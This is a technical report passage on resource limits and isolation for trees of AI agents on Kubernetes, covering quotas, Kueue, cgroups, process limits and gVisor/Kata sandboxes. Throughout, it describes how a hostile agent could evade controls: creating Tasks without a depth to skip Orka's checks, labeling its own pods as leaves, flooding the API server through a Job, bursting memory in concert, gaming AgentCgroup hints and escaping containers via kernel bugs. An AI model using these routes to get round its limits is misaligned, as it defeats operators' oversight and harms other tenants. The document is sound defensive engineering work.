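| 5 | 3 | 156 | 31 | 78 | 156 GiB |
| 10 | 3 | 1,111 | 111 | 555.5 | 1,111 GiB |

Real trees are irregular, but the formula gives an upper bound if *b* is the most sub-agents any agent may have and *d* is the greatest depth. If *b* only limits how many sub-agents an agent has at one time, the formula bounds the number of agents alive at any moment. The total created over a long task can be higher, because agents can keep replacing finished sub-agents with new ones.

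### How a quota can deadlock a tree

Suppose the 40-agent tree runs in a namespace with a quota of 13 pods. Each agent has its own pod and keeps it while waiting for its sub-agents' results, and the tree grows one level at a time. The first agent starts three others, and those start nine, which fills the quota. Each of the nine then asks for three leaves, and the API server rejects all 27 requests. The nine parents need their leaves' results to finish, but no leaf can start until a parent finishes and frees its pod.

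With a quota of 14, the same tree would finish slowly. Its leaves would run one at a time, and a parent could end once its three leaves had reported. When a tree grows level by level, the quota has to exceed the number of parents, (b^d − 1)/(b − 1). The threshold changes if the agents behave differently than the operator expected. If the 27 leaves also delegate, the tree has 40 parents and needs at least 41 pods. Two of the original trees in one namespace need at least 27 pods.

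The same thing can happen without a tight quota. If the quota allows 40 pods but the machines have room for 13, the API server accepts the leaves, but they wait indefinitely for a machine.

Most systems end the wait with a timeout. Orka, an open-source system, runs each sub-agent as a Kubernetes Job. According to Orka's *Multi-Agent Coordination*, a waiting parent checks on its children every five seconds from inside its own pod. By default, it gives up after ten minutes and returns whatever results it has. A deadlock would then look like a slow task with an incomplete answer, which is harder to diagnose than a task that hangs. The freed quota might also go to leaf agents whose parents have stopped waiting.

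### Ways to avoid the deadlock

A depth limit is the simplest remedy, but it also requires a limit on sub-agents per parent. With at most three sub-agents per parent and two levels below the first agent, the tree has at most 13 agents and fits the quota exactly. The nine agents at the lowest level have to do their work themselves. A trusted program has to track each agent's depth, and the depth limit fails if a second tree starts in the same namespace.

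An operator could also reserve some capacity for leaves. Kubernetes can restrict a quota to pods of a given PriorityClass, a setting normally used to rank pods for scheduling. The operator could define one class for parents and one for leaves, with equal priority, and divide the 13 pods into ten for parents and three for leaves. The first agent, its three children and six of the grandchildren would fill the parents' share. Those grandchildren's leaves would run three at a time, and as grandchildren finished, the remaining ones would take their places.

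The parents' share has to be larger than four, or the first agent and its children would fill it and deadlock one level higher. A trusted program must also assign the classes and stop leaves from delegating, because a hostile agent would label its own pods as leaves. Pods in neither class would count against neither quota, so the operator needs an admission rule that requires every pod to be in one of the two classes.

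Releasing the parents' pods while they wait removes the cause of the deadlock. Agent Sandbox can suspend a sandbox, which deletes its pod but keeps its storage, and recreate the pod later. The parent's processors and memory become available to the leaves, although its Sandbox object and disk space still count towards any quota on those. Suspension loses whatever was in memory, so an agent must first save its state to disk. Another program has to resume the agent when the results are ready.

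Some agent frameworks let a parent agent continue without waiting for its children, but this frees no quota if the parent's pod keeps running. Nous Research's *Kanban* contrasts a delegation call, which blocks the parent until the child returns, with a durable queue, where the parent adds a task and moves on. *Agent Delegation and Orchestration* describes a Kubernetes system in which delegation returns at once and the parent can do other work, but the parent still occupies its pod. In Agent Sandbox's example with Anthropic's work queue, the agent loop runs outside the cluster and the sandboxes only run tool calls, so a waiting agent needs no pod.

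Operators can also make sure that every pod eventually gives up its share of the quota. A quota can apply only to pods that have no deadline, and setting that quota to zero means every new pod must have one. An admission rule must also cap the deadline, because a hostile agent could otherwise set one several years away.

### Queueing with Kueue

ResourceQuota rejects a pod that would exceed the quota and leaves the requester to try again. Kueue, an extension to Kubernetes, can make the pod wait instead. According to its *Overview*, Kueue decides when a job should wait, when it may start, and when to delete its running pods to make room for another job.

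In a small example from Agent Sandbox, the administrator creates a queue with one processor and 1 GiB of memory, and a Sandbox names the queue in a label on its pod template. The Agent Sandbox controller creates the pod, and Kueue holds it until enough quota is free. Each sandbox requests a tenth of a processor and 200 MiB, so five fit in the queue's memory and the sixth waits.

Queueing alone does not prevent the deadlock. In the example with 13 pods, the 27 leaves would wait in Kueue's queue for parents that never finish. Kueue can admit some groups of pods together, but according to Kueue's *Run A Sandbox*, it treats each Sandbox pod as a separate workload, so it admits a parent without checking that there is also room for its children. Kueue could delete a parent's pod to make room for a leaf, but the parent would lose any unsaved work. A separate queue for leaves works like a separate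 ResourceQuota, as long as parents cannot borrow the leaf queue's capacity.

Kueue's main advantage is that an agent does not have to keep retrying. One Kueue queue can also serve several namespaces. However, a Sandbox pod waiting in Kueue already exists, so it counts towards the namespace's ResourceQuota. If the ResourceQuota is tighter than Kueue's quota, the API server rejects pods before Kueue can queue them.

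Verda, a cloud provider, notes that workloads without the queue label bypass Kueue in its set-up. An agent that writes its own specifications could omit the label, so an admission rule should require it. Kueue also does not control how long an admitted sandbox runs.

### Matching a quota to one tree

The API server counts an object against the quota of the namespace that contains it, whichever agent asked for it. A tree with agents in two namespaces can therefore use both quotas, and when two trees share a namespace, either can use up the quota and block the other from creating more objects. A hostile agent with permission to create pods can do this without an exploit, by creating pods that do nothing.

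One namespace per tree solves both problems with standard Kubernetes features. Before the first agent starts, a trusted controller creates the namespace with its ResourceQuota, LimitRange and other policies, and gives the agent rights only in that namespace. The agent cannot create the namespace itself, because doing so usually requires cluster-wide privileges. The operator still has to watch the sum of all the quotas, because if that sum exceeds the cluster's capacity, machines are allocated first come, first served, even when each tree is within its own limit.

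This arrangement limits the whole tree but not its branches, so one sub-agent can use the entire quota and leave none for its siblings. An operator could limit each branch if namespaces could contain other namespaces. Kubernetes (2020) introduced an extension with this structure, the Hierarchical Namespace Controller (HNC). It copied policies from a parent namespace to its children, and let users with only limited permissions in the parent create subnamespaces. Quotas covering a namespace and its descendants reached beta in version 1.1.0, but the project's code has been archived and read-only since 17 April 2025 (Kubernetes, *HNC v1.1.0*), so it would be unwise to build a new agent platform on it.

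Rancher, a platform for managing Kubernetes clusters, offers a partial substitute. Its *Resource Quota Type Reference* describes quotas for single namespaces and for projects, which are groups of namespaces. An operator could give each tree a project and each major branch a namespace, though deeper branches would have to share those namespaces.

A custom controller could also watch usage and adjust the quotas of several namespaces, as the Kubernetes documentation suggests for more complex policies. Such a controller reacts after usage has changed, so it should start with low quotas and raise them. With high initial quotas, a fast-growing tree could exceed the intended total before the controller lowered them.

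### Limits kept by a spawning controller

A controller that creates every sub-agent can apply limits based on the structure of the tree, because it can record each agent's parent. Hortator, one such controller, starts agents as pods and lets supervising agents spawn workers. Its documentation for version 0.1.0 lists rate limits, content policies and tool access as rules operators can declare. It mentions no depth limit or quota for a whole tree, so operators should not assume that Hortator has either.

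Orka does document such limits. When a parent agent delegates work, it creates a custom resource called a Task. Before starting a Job for the Task, the controller checks that the parent may use the requested type of agent and that the Task is within the limits on depth and on active children per parent. The defaults of three levels and five active children allow up to 156 agents at once, so the operator still needs a ResourceQuota.

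The check on active children may also cause a small deadlock. The code in Orka's documentation counts pending Tasks as active, apparently including the one it is deciding whether to start. If a parent with a limit of three created three Tasks before the controller had started any, the limit would already be reached and all three would keep waiting.

Orka's limits should stop an honest agent from delegating too much, but they would not stop a hostile one. The program in the parent's pod writes the child's depth onto the Task, and the controller skips all three checks if the depth is missing. An agent with access to the pod's ServiceAccount token could create a Task without a depth, and the controller would treat it as the start of a new tree. The documented permissions also let these pods create and update the objects that define agents and their limits.

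A sturdier design would store the limits and the record of which agent created which where agents can't change them. Kubernetes normally ties a pod's token to that pod and passes the pod's name to admission control along with the username. A trusted service could use that name to look up the calling agent's depth in the tree, then create the child for the agent and record the child's depth as one greater.

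### Load on the API server

A quota limits how many objects exist at one time, but not how quickly an agent creates and deletes them. An agent with a quota of one pod can delete and recreate that pod repeatedly. The API server also has to process the requests it rejects. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends limiting the rate of agents' actions as well as their budgets.

Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes a built-in way to share the API server's capacity. The server has a fixed number of seats, which limits how many requests it can handle at once. Most requests take one seat, but a request to list many objects may take several. The server assigns every request to a priority level with its own share of the seats. If a level is full, further requests to it wait in a queue or fail with error 429.

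By default, the API server handles requests from Kubernetes' own controllers at a different priority level from requests by the service accounts that pods use. An agent that floods the API server therefore cannot stop those controllers from working. But it can get around this separation by creating a Job that asks for 1,000 pods in parallel. The agent sends only one request, and the Job controller then sends the requests for pods at its own, higher level. An admission policy that caps parallelism would prevent this.

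Within a priority level, the Kubernetes API server divides requests into flows, usually by username or by the namespace of the requested object, and tries to treat the flows equally. If it divides them by username, agents that share a ServiceAccount also share a flow, so one busy agent can delay the others. Separate accounts prevent this, but they also give a large tree of agents more flows and therefore a larger share of the server's capacity.

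The server assigns each flow a few queues, and a quiet flow is crowded out when busy ones fill all of its queues. This becomes much more likely as the number of busy flows grows. With 64 queues and eight per flow, the Kubernetes project calculates that the chance is about 0.05% with four busy flows and 36% with sixteen. Doubling the number of queues to 128 reduces the chance with sixteen busy flows to 2.7%. If each tree has its own namespace, an operator can divide agents' requests by namespace instead of by account, so that a tree gets one share however many accounts it has.

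These limits do not apply to opening a shell in a container, following a log, or any request from a member of the administrators' group `system:masters`. An agent should not have credentials from that group in any case.

A broker moves the load elsewhere. Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* explains that the controller does not limit its own request rate by default and may create up to 300 sandboxes in one batch to refill a pool. If a growing tree takes many sandboxes at once, the controller refills the pool while other agents are still requesting sandboxes. The documentation recommends a cap of 100 new sandboxes per second for busy clusters and puts the sustained maximum for one pool at about 70 to 85 per second. Adding more parallel workers to the controller can slow it down, because they compete for seats and try to change the same objects.

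By default, the controller's requests also share a priority level with those of ordinary pods, including agents. Agent Sandbox supplies an optional configuration that gives the controller its own capacity and separates urgent claims from routine refills. In the project's measurements, this configuration did not affect speed on an uncongested cluster. It is more useful where hostile or malfunctioning agents can call the API server directly.

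A webhook that checks new agents can also create a deadlock if it looks up each agent's parent through the API server. If these lookups share a priority level with the requests to create agents, the creation requests can take every seat while they wait for the webhook, leaving none for the lookups. Kubernetes recommends putting such follow-up requests at a higher priority level or exempting them, which is the same remedy as reserving pods for the leaves of a tree.

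## Limits on processes inside one container

A pod's limits cover every process an agent starts there, declared or not, because the kernel applies them through control groups (cgroups). *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that cgroups form a tree and that every process belongs to exactly one of them. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup. A limit on a cgroup applies to everything below it, and no setting lower in the tree can override that limit.

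### How pod limits reach the kernel

When a pod arrives on a node, the kubelet creates a cgroup for it. According to Kubernetes (2026), the container runtime then manages a smaller cgroup for each container. The kubelet and the runtime both write limits into files that the kernel reads.

| Resource | Where the operator sets the limit | Cgroup file | What the kernel does at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
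| Processor time | Pod specification | `cpu.max` | Pauses the processes until the next period |
| Memory, soft limit | Kubelet configuration, off by default | `memory.high` | Slows the processes and reclaims memory |
| Memory, hard limit | Pod specification | `memory.max` | Kills processes |
| Number of processes | Kubelet configuration | `pids.max` | Refuses to start new ones |

The processor limit caps the total processor time that a container's processes can use in each period, which is normally 100,000 microseconds (a tenth of a second). A container limited to half a processor gets 50,000 microseconds per period. Once its processes have used that time between them, they all wait for the next period, so the agent can't get more time by starting more processes.

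Above the soft memory limit, the kernel slows the processes down and tries to take memory back from them, for example by dropping cached files. It never kills a process for exceeding this limit, and memory use can still rise past it. Kubernetes' *KEP-2570* (2021), the design document for this feature, calculates the limit as

soft limit = request + factor × (hard limit − request).

With a request of 500 MiB, a hard limit of 1,000 MiB and a factor of 0.9, the soft limit is 950 MiB, and the kernel starts slowing the container there. Kubernetes cancelled a planned wider release of this feature in v1.28 after tests in which a process that allocated memory quickly got stuck at the soft limit indefinitely. Linux 5.9 and later avoid this problem. The feature has been on by default since v1.37, but it sets no soft limit until an operator chooses a factor, so most containers have only the hard limit.

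When a cgroup reaches its hard memory limit, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory and, if that fails, kills processes. It kills only processes in that cgroup, so other pods are safe. By default, current versions of Kubernetes tell the kernel to kill all of a container's processes together, so a test run that uses too much memory also ends the agent that started it. According to Heo, memory accounting misses some uses but covers all the major ones, including kernel data structures and network buffers.

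At the process limit, existing processes keep running, but any attempt to start another fails with an error. Threads also count towards the limit.

### A runaway loop of processes

Suppose an agent writes a script in which every running copy keeps starting another copy. The number of processes doubles each round, so one process becomes 32,768 after 15 rounds. On some Linux installations, that is the most the whole machine can have.

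A processor limit slows a loop of self-copying processes but doesn't stop it. A memory limit of 4 GiB stops the loop before it uses up the machine's 32,768 process numbers only if each copy uses more than 128 KiB (4 GiB / 32,768). A hostile agent could stay below that by using threads, which share most of their memory. Once the process numbers run out, neither other pods nor the kubelet can start processes. The Kubernetes project described in 2019 how this could spread. The node fails, a replacement pod starts on another machine, and the loop begins again there.

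With a limit of 1,000 processes per pod, the loop stops making copies in its tenth round. The agent in that pod may then be unable to run any tool, since a tool call usually needs a new process too. Other pods continue normally. The existing copies keep running and using processor time, so somebody has to delete the pod.

### Where operators set the process limit

A pod's specification can't currently include a process limit. Kubernetes' *Process ID Limits And Reservations* explains that operators set the limit with `PodPidsLimit` in the kubelet's configuration, and that it applies to every pod on that node. In the documentation's example, a machine has 262,144 process IDs and fewer than 250 pods, so each pod can have 1,000 IDs.

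The default process limit per pod depends on the supplier. Red Hat sets it to 4,096 in its OpenShift service on Amazon's cloud. Broadcom's *PodPidsLimit Configuration and Recommended Values in VKS* gives a default of −1, meaning no limit per pod, and recommends keeping it. The kubelet then falls back on the node's process limit for all its pods combined, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-757*. A single agent that keeps starting processes in a loop could therefore stop every other pod on the node from starting any, so operators of untrusted agents should check this setting first.

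A per-pod limit doesn't stop many pods from exhausting the node's process IDs together. With a limit of 4,096 each, 64 pods could use all 262,144. Operators can reserve some IDs for the operating system and the kubelet. The kubelet can also evict pods when IDs run low, but it checks only periodically, and a loop that creates processes quickly can exhaust the node's IDs between checks. If a pod runs in a virtual machine, as with Kata Containers, the node counts only the virtual machine's own threads, so a loop inside exhausts the virtual machine's IDs instead.

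*KEP-6063*, a Kubernetes proposal from May 2026, would add a process limit to the pod specification, partly for AI agent sandboxes. An operator could allow 4,096 processes per pod on a node but only 2,048 in each agent's pod. The lower limit would apply, so an agent that writes its own pod specification could not exceed the node's limit. But it could leave the field out and get the full 4,096, so the operator would need an admission rule or a default that fills the field in. The feature is due in v1.38 as experimental and turned off by default.

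### How much memory coding agents use

Memory limits are harder to choose than process limits because an honest agent's memory use varies so much. Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured this in February 2026 in *AgentCgroup*. They ran one agent framework, Claude Code, on software tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark, using a single machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They gave each task its own container with no resource limits and recorded processor and memory use every second.

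The study ran 111 different tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on the same machine, and 33 of those tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as well, which runs in the cloud. The 144 tasks it reports are therefore 144 runs of 111 tasks.

The framework itself steadily used about 185 MB of memory. Nearly all memory use above that came from programs started by tools, such as test suites and package installers, which raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. Processor use was low, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so memory limits how many agents fit on a machine.

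The researchers counted a burst whenever memory exceeded 300 MB. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but accounted for 98.5% of bursts. With GLM, they took up 35.8% of the time and accounted for 67.3% of bursts. The paper puts the Haiku figure in a heading as if it described agents generally, but with GLM about a third of bursts happened outside tool calls. A controller that acts only when a tool call starts or ends would handle those bursts less well.

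To test repeatability, the researchers ran one task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent changed different files and wrote a different solution each time. Three runs of one task are weak evidence, and the reported differences in run time are a poor guide to memory use. In the wider data, the number of turns an agent took had almost no correlation with its peak memory.

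Peak memory varied about twentyfold across tasks run with the same framework, from 197 MB to 4 GB. In Hong's measurements, the framework mattered far more than the task, but they covered only eleven coding tasks. Operators whose agents work on many different code bases are likely to see variation closer to twentyfold.

### Reserving for the peak or the average

Suppose every agent on a 128 GB machine uses memory like the one in the medical-imaging task. If each pod reserves the peak of 4,060 MB, the machine has room for 31 agents, which on average use 6.5% of the memory they reserve. If each pod instead has a hard limit at the average of 264 MB, about 480 agents fit, but the kernel will kill any agent's container during its first large test run.

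As a compromise, a Kubernetes pod can request slightly more memory than its average use and have its limit set at its peak use. At rest, 100 agents use about 230 MB each, or 23 GB in total, which leaves room for 27 full bursts at once. The paper reports that demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time. On average, two or fewer agents would therefore be at their peak, and if they burst independently, the machine would rarely run short of memory.

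A hostile agent tree can make all its agents burst at once. A hundred agents could try to use 406 GB while each stays within its own limit, and the kernel might then kill processes in unrelated pods to free memory. Overcommitting memory is reasonable within one tree, where the agents mostly harm each other. When mutually untrusted trees share a machine, their hard limits should add up to no more than its memory, even though much of that memory will sit idle.

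Killing an agent's container also discards everything the agent has learned about the task, and a replacement takes time to start. In the study, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total task time. Zheng and colleagues write that the agent's context cannot be checkpointed or moved, which is true of their set-up, where the agent and its tools share a container and the context exists only in memory. If the agent loop runs somewhere else, it can continue after the container with its tools is killed. Kubernetes v1.37 also added experimental support for saving a whole pod and restoring it later.

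Limits may affect results even if they don't kill any processes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings can shift scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points.

### A separate cgroup for each tool call

AgentCgroup, Zheng and colleagues' controller, gives each tool call its own limits within the container's overall budget. A shell wrapper intercepts each command the agent framework runs, creates a child cgroup, moves the command's process into it, and removes the cgroup when the command ends. Any process the command launches starts in the same child cgroup. The wrapper also records each call's peak memory, which can't be determined from a reading for the whole container.

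Heo discourages moving processes between cgroups often, because it is fairly slow and memory they have already used stays charged to the old group. The wrapper moves each process before its command has done any work, so the old group is charged for little memory.

The controller enforces its limits through eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the Linux kernel. An ordinary monitoring program could react too late because memory use grows so quickly. At the fastest rate in the study, 3 GB per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds allows another 150 MB, which may be more than the container has left. The paper instead argues that such a program needs tens of milliseconds to react and the burst would be over by then, but that can't be the reason, because the bursts last one or two seconds. When memory runs short, AgentCgroup slows the low-priority calls first and then freezes them, which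 stops their processes without losing their state.

The agent can also declare how much memory it expects a call to need. For example, it might set a variable to `memory:high` before running a test suite and to `memory:low` before reading a file. The wrapper turns this value into a soft limit for that call. If the kernel kills the call or slows it too much, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output that gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller job. The agent reads this message like any other tool result and can, for example, run one test file instead of the whole suite.

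### The test with three processes

The researchers tested the kernel part by replaying memory traces from their earlier runs. They gave three processes 1,100 MB in total. One had high priority and peaked at 421 MB, and two had low priority and peaked at 406 MB each, for a combined demand of 1,233 MB. Without isolation, the kernel killed one low-priority process. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. The paper reports this as a rise in survival from 66% to 100%, which means that one more of the three processes survived.

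The paper also reports that the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority process's memory requests fell 29%, from 70.97 to 50.14 milliseconds. The two improvements came from different tests, and this one was easier because it provided 1,300 MB, slightly more than the processes needed.

These results show that slowing some processes can keep them all running when the shortage is small and brief. They are weak evidence about a production cluster. The traces ran at 50 times their original speed on a four-core machine, with a modified Linux kernel whose changes were still under review. The test ran no model, so it did not cover the resource hints or an agent's response to feedback. It compared the method only with no isolation, so it does not show how much the new kernel hooks improve on an ordinary soft limit.

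### Hints from a hostile agent

A hostile agent could label every call `memory:high`. Zheng and colleagues treat these hints as advisory, and the feedback corrects agents that request too little memory, but the design does not penalise requesting too much.

A system can instead infer the hint from the command. *TideSand* (2026), which is about packing agents' sandboxes onto shared machines, does this in the version of AgentCgroup it uses for comparison. File operations and light shell commands may add 256 MiB to the sandbox's current memory use, package downloads may add 1 GiB, and everything else may go up to the sandbox's full limit. The agent can no longer simply declare a high need, but a script it has just written counts as "everything else", so the script gets the highest class, three times the processor weight of the lowest class, and protection for its memory when the machine runs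 short. The operator should set priority between different users' agents.

An agent can also avoid the wrapper by having a Python program start another process directly, without the shell command that the wrapper catches. The new process then stays in its parent's cgroup. If the wrapper runs with the agent's privileges, code written by the agent can do whatever the wrapper can, including raising a child cgroup's limit or moving processes between child cgroups.

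The agent still can't leave its container's cgroup. Heo explains that a user who controls part of the cgroup tree cannot move processes out of that part, and nothing inside it can escape the limits set higher in the tree. So even if every hint is false, the limits on processor time, memory and process count hold unless the agent gains administrator rights on the node or compromises the kernel. False hints only disrupt how resources are divided within the agent's own container, which undermines the agent process's protection from its own tools.

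*TideSand* could not create child cgroups for commands run in its containers, so it applied the limits to the whole sandbox instead. On such a platform, a limit meant for one tool call also covers the agent and any programs still running from earlier calls.

### Resizing pods and sharing a budget

Kubernetes (2025) declared in-place resizing of a running pod's resources stable in v1.35, in December 2025, although Zheng and colleagues later described it as an alpha feature. Previously, changing a limit meant deleting the pod and creating a new one. Now a program with permission can send the new limit to the API server, and the kubelet updates the cgroups, often without a restart. If the node doesn't have enough spare resources, the request waits.

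Resizing goes through the API server and the kubelet, so it is poorly suited to a burst that has already started. A trusted tool server could raise the limit before a test suite runs and lower it afterwards. Lowering a memory limit carries some risk, because memory use may rise after the kubelet checks that it is below the new limit but before the change takes effect. In-place resizing covers only CPU and memory, and the proposed process limit would stay fixed for the life of the pod.

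The agent should not have permission to resize pods, because with it the agent could raise its own limits. Resize requests go to a separate subresource, `pods/resize`, so an admission policy that lists only `pods` doesn't check them.

Kubernetes can also set one budget for all the containers in a pod. This feature has been in beta since v1.34, and the budget has been resizable by default since v1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026). With this budget, an operator can get part of AgentCgroup's benefit on an unmodified kernel by putting the agent and its tools in separate containers of one pod. If the pod has a budget of 4 GiB and the tool container has a limit of 3.5 GiB, a runaway test suite reaches the container's limit before the pod's. The kernel then kills the tools and leaves the agent running with at least 512 MiB available, more than twice what Claude Code used at rest. However, the agent framework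 must send commands to the tool container instead of starting them itself, and all the tools still share one limit.

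## Isolating untrusted code from the host kernel

The kernel enforces cgroup limits, and on an ordinary node the same kernel also handles every system call the agent makes. A hostile agent that exploits a kernel bug could lift its own limits, read other pods' memory and take the ServiceAccount token of every pod on the machine. Operators can reduce this risk by restricting the pod's access to parts of the kernel or by running the pod on a separate kernel.

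### What an ordinary container shares

All ordinary containers on a node share one kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in any of them might let code escape its container. Moore and Zenla (2025) found in *Goldilocks Isolation* that container escapes usually include a kernel exploit. Both work for Edera, which sells a competing way to isolate containers.

A pod's specification can limit how much of the kernel the pod's code can reach by requesting a seccomp filter, which checks each system call against a list. The default list blocks several dozen calls that ordinary programs rarely need, such as those that load code into the kernel. Kubernetes applies no filter unless the pod requests one or the operator turns on a default in the kubelet's configuration.

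A pod can also drop its capabilities, about 40 administrator rights such as mounting file systems and changing network settings. Without them, even a process running as administrator inside the container can't use the kernel functions they protect.

User namespaces give a container its own set of user IDs. If a pod sets `hostUsers: false`, a process can run as root inside its container while the host treats it as an ordinary user. Code that escapes through a mistake in the container's configuration then has few rights on the host, but a bug that gives control of the kernel bypasses this protection. Creating a user namespace from inside a container lets a process reach more kernel code, so the default seccomp filter normally blocks processes from doing so.

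The sample sandbox in Podala Narasimha's paper uses the default filter, drops all capabilities, runs as an ordinary user and makes the container's root file system read-only. It does not turn on a user namespace, which would be easy to add on nodes that support it.

These settings can't remove the calls that nearly every program needs. Dirty Pipe, a 2022 Linux flaw, was in the code for pipes, which programs use to pass data to each other. According to Moore and Zenla, it let an unprivileged user write to memory that should have been read-only. A container with no capabilities could still reach the pipe code.

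*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) reported that leading models could break out of some containers in a controlled test.

Sharing a kernel also lets containers slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested this by running a memory-intensive program and adding a competing one every ten minutes, up to seven. The paper found that the first program slowed down in ordinary containers because they were all competing for locks in the host kernel's memory allocator. It did not slow down this way in small virtual machines, because each machine kept reusing memory it already had. A hostile agent could therefore slow other containers while staying within its own processor and memory limits.

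### One file-open call in three runtimes

Suppose an agent writes a Python script that opens `/workspace/data.csv`. In an ordinary container, the script's system call goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel applies the seccomp filter, looks up the path in the container's view of the file system, checks the user's permissions and returns a file descriptor. This code has full control of the machine, so one exploitable bug in it is enough for the script to reach the host. A bug in the program that sets up the container, usually runc, can also be enough. Moore and Zenla describe a 2024 runc bug that leaked a reference to the host's files into new containers.

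gVisor is a kernel that Google wrote as an ordinary program, mostly in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), it has two main parts: the Sentry, which handles system calls, and the Gofer, which handles files. gVisor intercepts the script's call, and the Sentry works out which file the path refers to. If the file is on the host, the Sentry asks the Gofer for it, and the Gofer makes its own call to the host's kernel. The host's kernel still opens a file, but the script has no direct contact with it.

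To reach the host, the script normally has to exploit the Sentry and then a second bug in the host's kernel, using only the system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. A flaw in the Gofer could offer another route. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than a full virtual machine's because gVisor still depends on the host's operating system.

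Kata Containers puts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. When a script in the pod opens a file, its system call goes to the guest kernel, which handles it as Linux would on any computer. If the file is on a virtual disk, the guest kernel requests the data from the virtual machine monitor, a host program that imitates hardware. If the file is in a directory that the host shares with the virtual machine, a helper program on the host opens it instead.

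An attacker usually has to take over the guest kernel before exploiting the monitor, the file-sharing helper or KVM, the Linux component that runs virtual machines. Moore and Zenla point out that KVM is part of the host's kernel, so the design still depends on that whole kernel being secure. They also cite research attacks on Kata and on Firecracker, Amazon's monitor for small virtual machines, that worked by getting the host's kernel to carry out operations for the guest.

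With either gVisor or Kata, every process in the pod uses the substitute kernel, including tools and sub-agents that nobody declared. The operator also has to patch the isolation software, and Podala Narasimha lists flaws in it as a remaining risk.

Some information can leak between sandboxes even if no code escapes. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files on the host. The host keeps recently read files in memory, and sandboxes that use the same file may share that copy. The paper examines leaks through this shared memory between both containers and virtual machines. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping agents that handle one customer's secrets off machines that run another customer's agents.

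### What the extra kernel costs

Moore and Zenla tested several runtimes on a physical server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. They used images already on the machine and averaged five runs. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed system calls on a server with an AMD EPYC 9654 processor. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. The platform's machines average about 190 processor cores and 1.6 TB of memory.

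| Measurement | Ordinary container | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up time (Moore and Zenla) | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.9 s (Kata), 2.4 s (Firecracker) |
| Prime-number test, events per second (Moore and Zenla) | 368 | 367 | 367 (Kata) |
| Simplest system call (Wu and colleagues) | 404 ns | Not measured | 96 ns (Kata-style) |
| Sandboxes running stably on one machine (Huang and colleagues) | 3,200 | Not used | 800 (Firecracker) |

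Isolation barely slows pure calculation, because it rarely involves the kernel. The surprising system-call result depends on which kernel handles the call. A call inside a virtual machine goes to the guest kernel and never leaves the machine, while the ordinary container's call entered the host's kernel, where protections against processor flaws such as Meltdown added about 300 nanoseconds.

Real programs also read files, start processes and request memory. A Linux kernel compiled 5% slower on Edera's runtime than on Docker, but 59% faster than on gVisor and 52% faster than on Kata. In a web-server test, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. These figures come from Edera, which competes with gVisor and Kata, so operators should repeat the tests with their own agents' tools.

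*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to sequential file reads. The paper describes this overhead as negligible for its healthcare agents because they wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model reply. That reasoning applies less well to coding agents, which spend much of their time running tools. Wu and colleagues put tool execution at about 40% of an agent's total completion time. At that share, a runtime that makes tools take 50% longer makes the whole task take about 20% longer.

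Virtual machines also need more memory. According to Huang and colleagues, the host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file data, and memory freed inside the guest doesn't return to the host unless the guest reports it. Clearing out unused file data and reporting free memory reduced memory use by 21.2% in their tests. DeepSeek's ordinary containers run inside larger virtual machines, so code that escapes a container reaches a shared virtual machine before the physical host.

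Kata, unlike gVisor, needs a processor with virtualisation support. Most cloud nodes are themselves virtual machines, so the operator must either choose a machine type that allows one virtual machine to run inside another or rent a physical server. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which nesting increased start-up time by 114% and cut the throughput of some programs by a factor of up to 4.3.

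Larger memory pages recover much of that loss. On agent tasks with nesting, ParaCell, an experimental runtime, cut the estimated completion time by 24.8% compared with a Kata-style virtual machine. When the virtual machine used 2 MB pages instead of the usual 4 KB, ParaCell's advantage fell to 1%. But large pages are poorly suited to agents' short bursts of memory use. In Wu and colleagues' coding runs with Claude Code, large pages increased memory use by 23.3% on average.

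GPUs are easiest to use from ordinary containers. gVisor can forward requests to the host's NVIDIA driver, but this exposes the driver to the agent's code. A virtual machine usually needs a whole GPU assigned to it, and support varies. The platform table in Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, which covers its Kata-based product, lists NVIDIA's H100 as a technology preview on physical servers and a developer preview on Microsoft's cloud, and lists no H100 support on Amazon's or Google's cloud. An agent that calls its model over the network often needs no GPU in its sandbox.

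### RuntimeClass and dedicated nodes

A pod selects its runtime by naming a RuntimeClass, a cluster-wide Kubernetes object. The example in Kubernetes' *Customizing containerd* creates a RuntimeClass called `gvisor` that points to a handler of the same name. A pod then sets `runtimeClassName: gvisor`. The kubelet passes the handler's name to the container runtime, which looks up the program to start in its own configuration on that node. The name alone doesn't ensure that the pod runs in gVisor, so the operator has to install and configure gVisor on the node first.

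A pod fails if its `runtimeClassName` field names a RuntimeClass that doesn't exist or one whose handler the node can't run. If the pod omits the field, it normally starts as an ordinary container without any warning. An admission rule that requires the right class prevents this.

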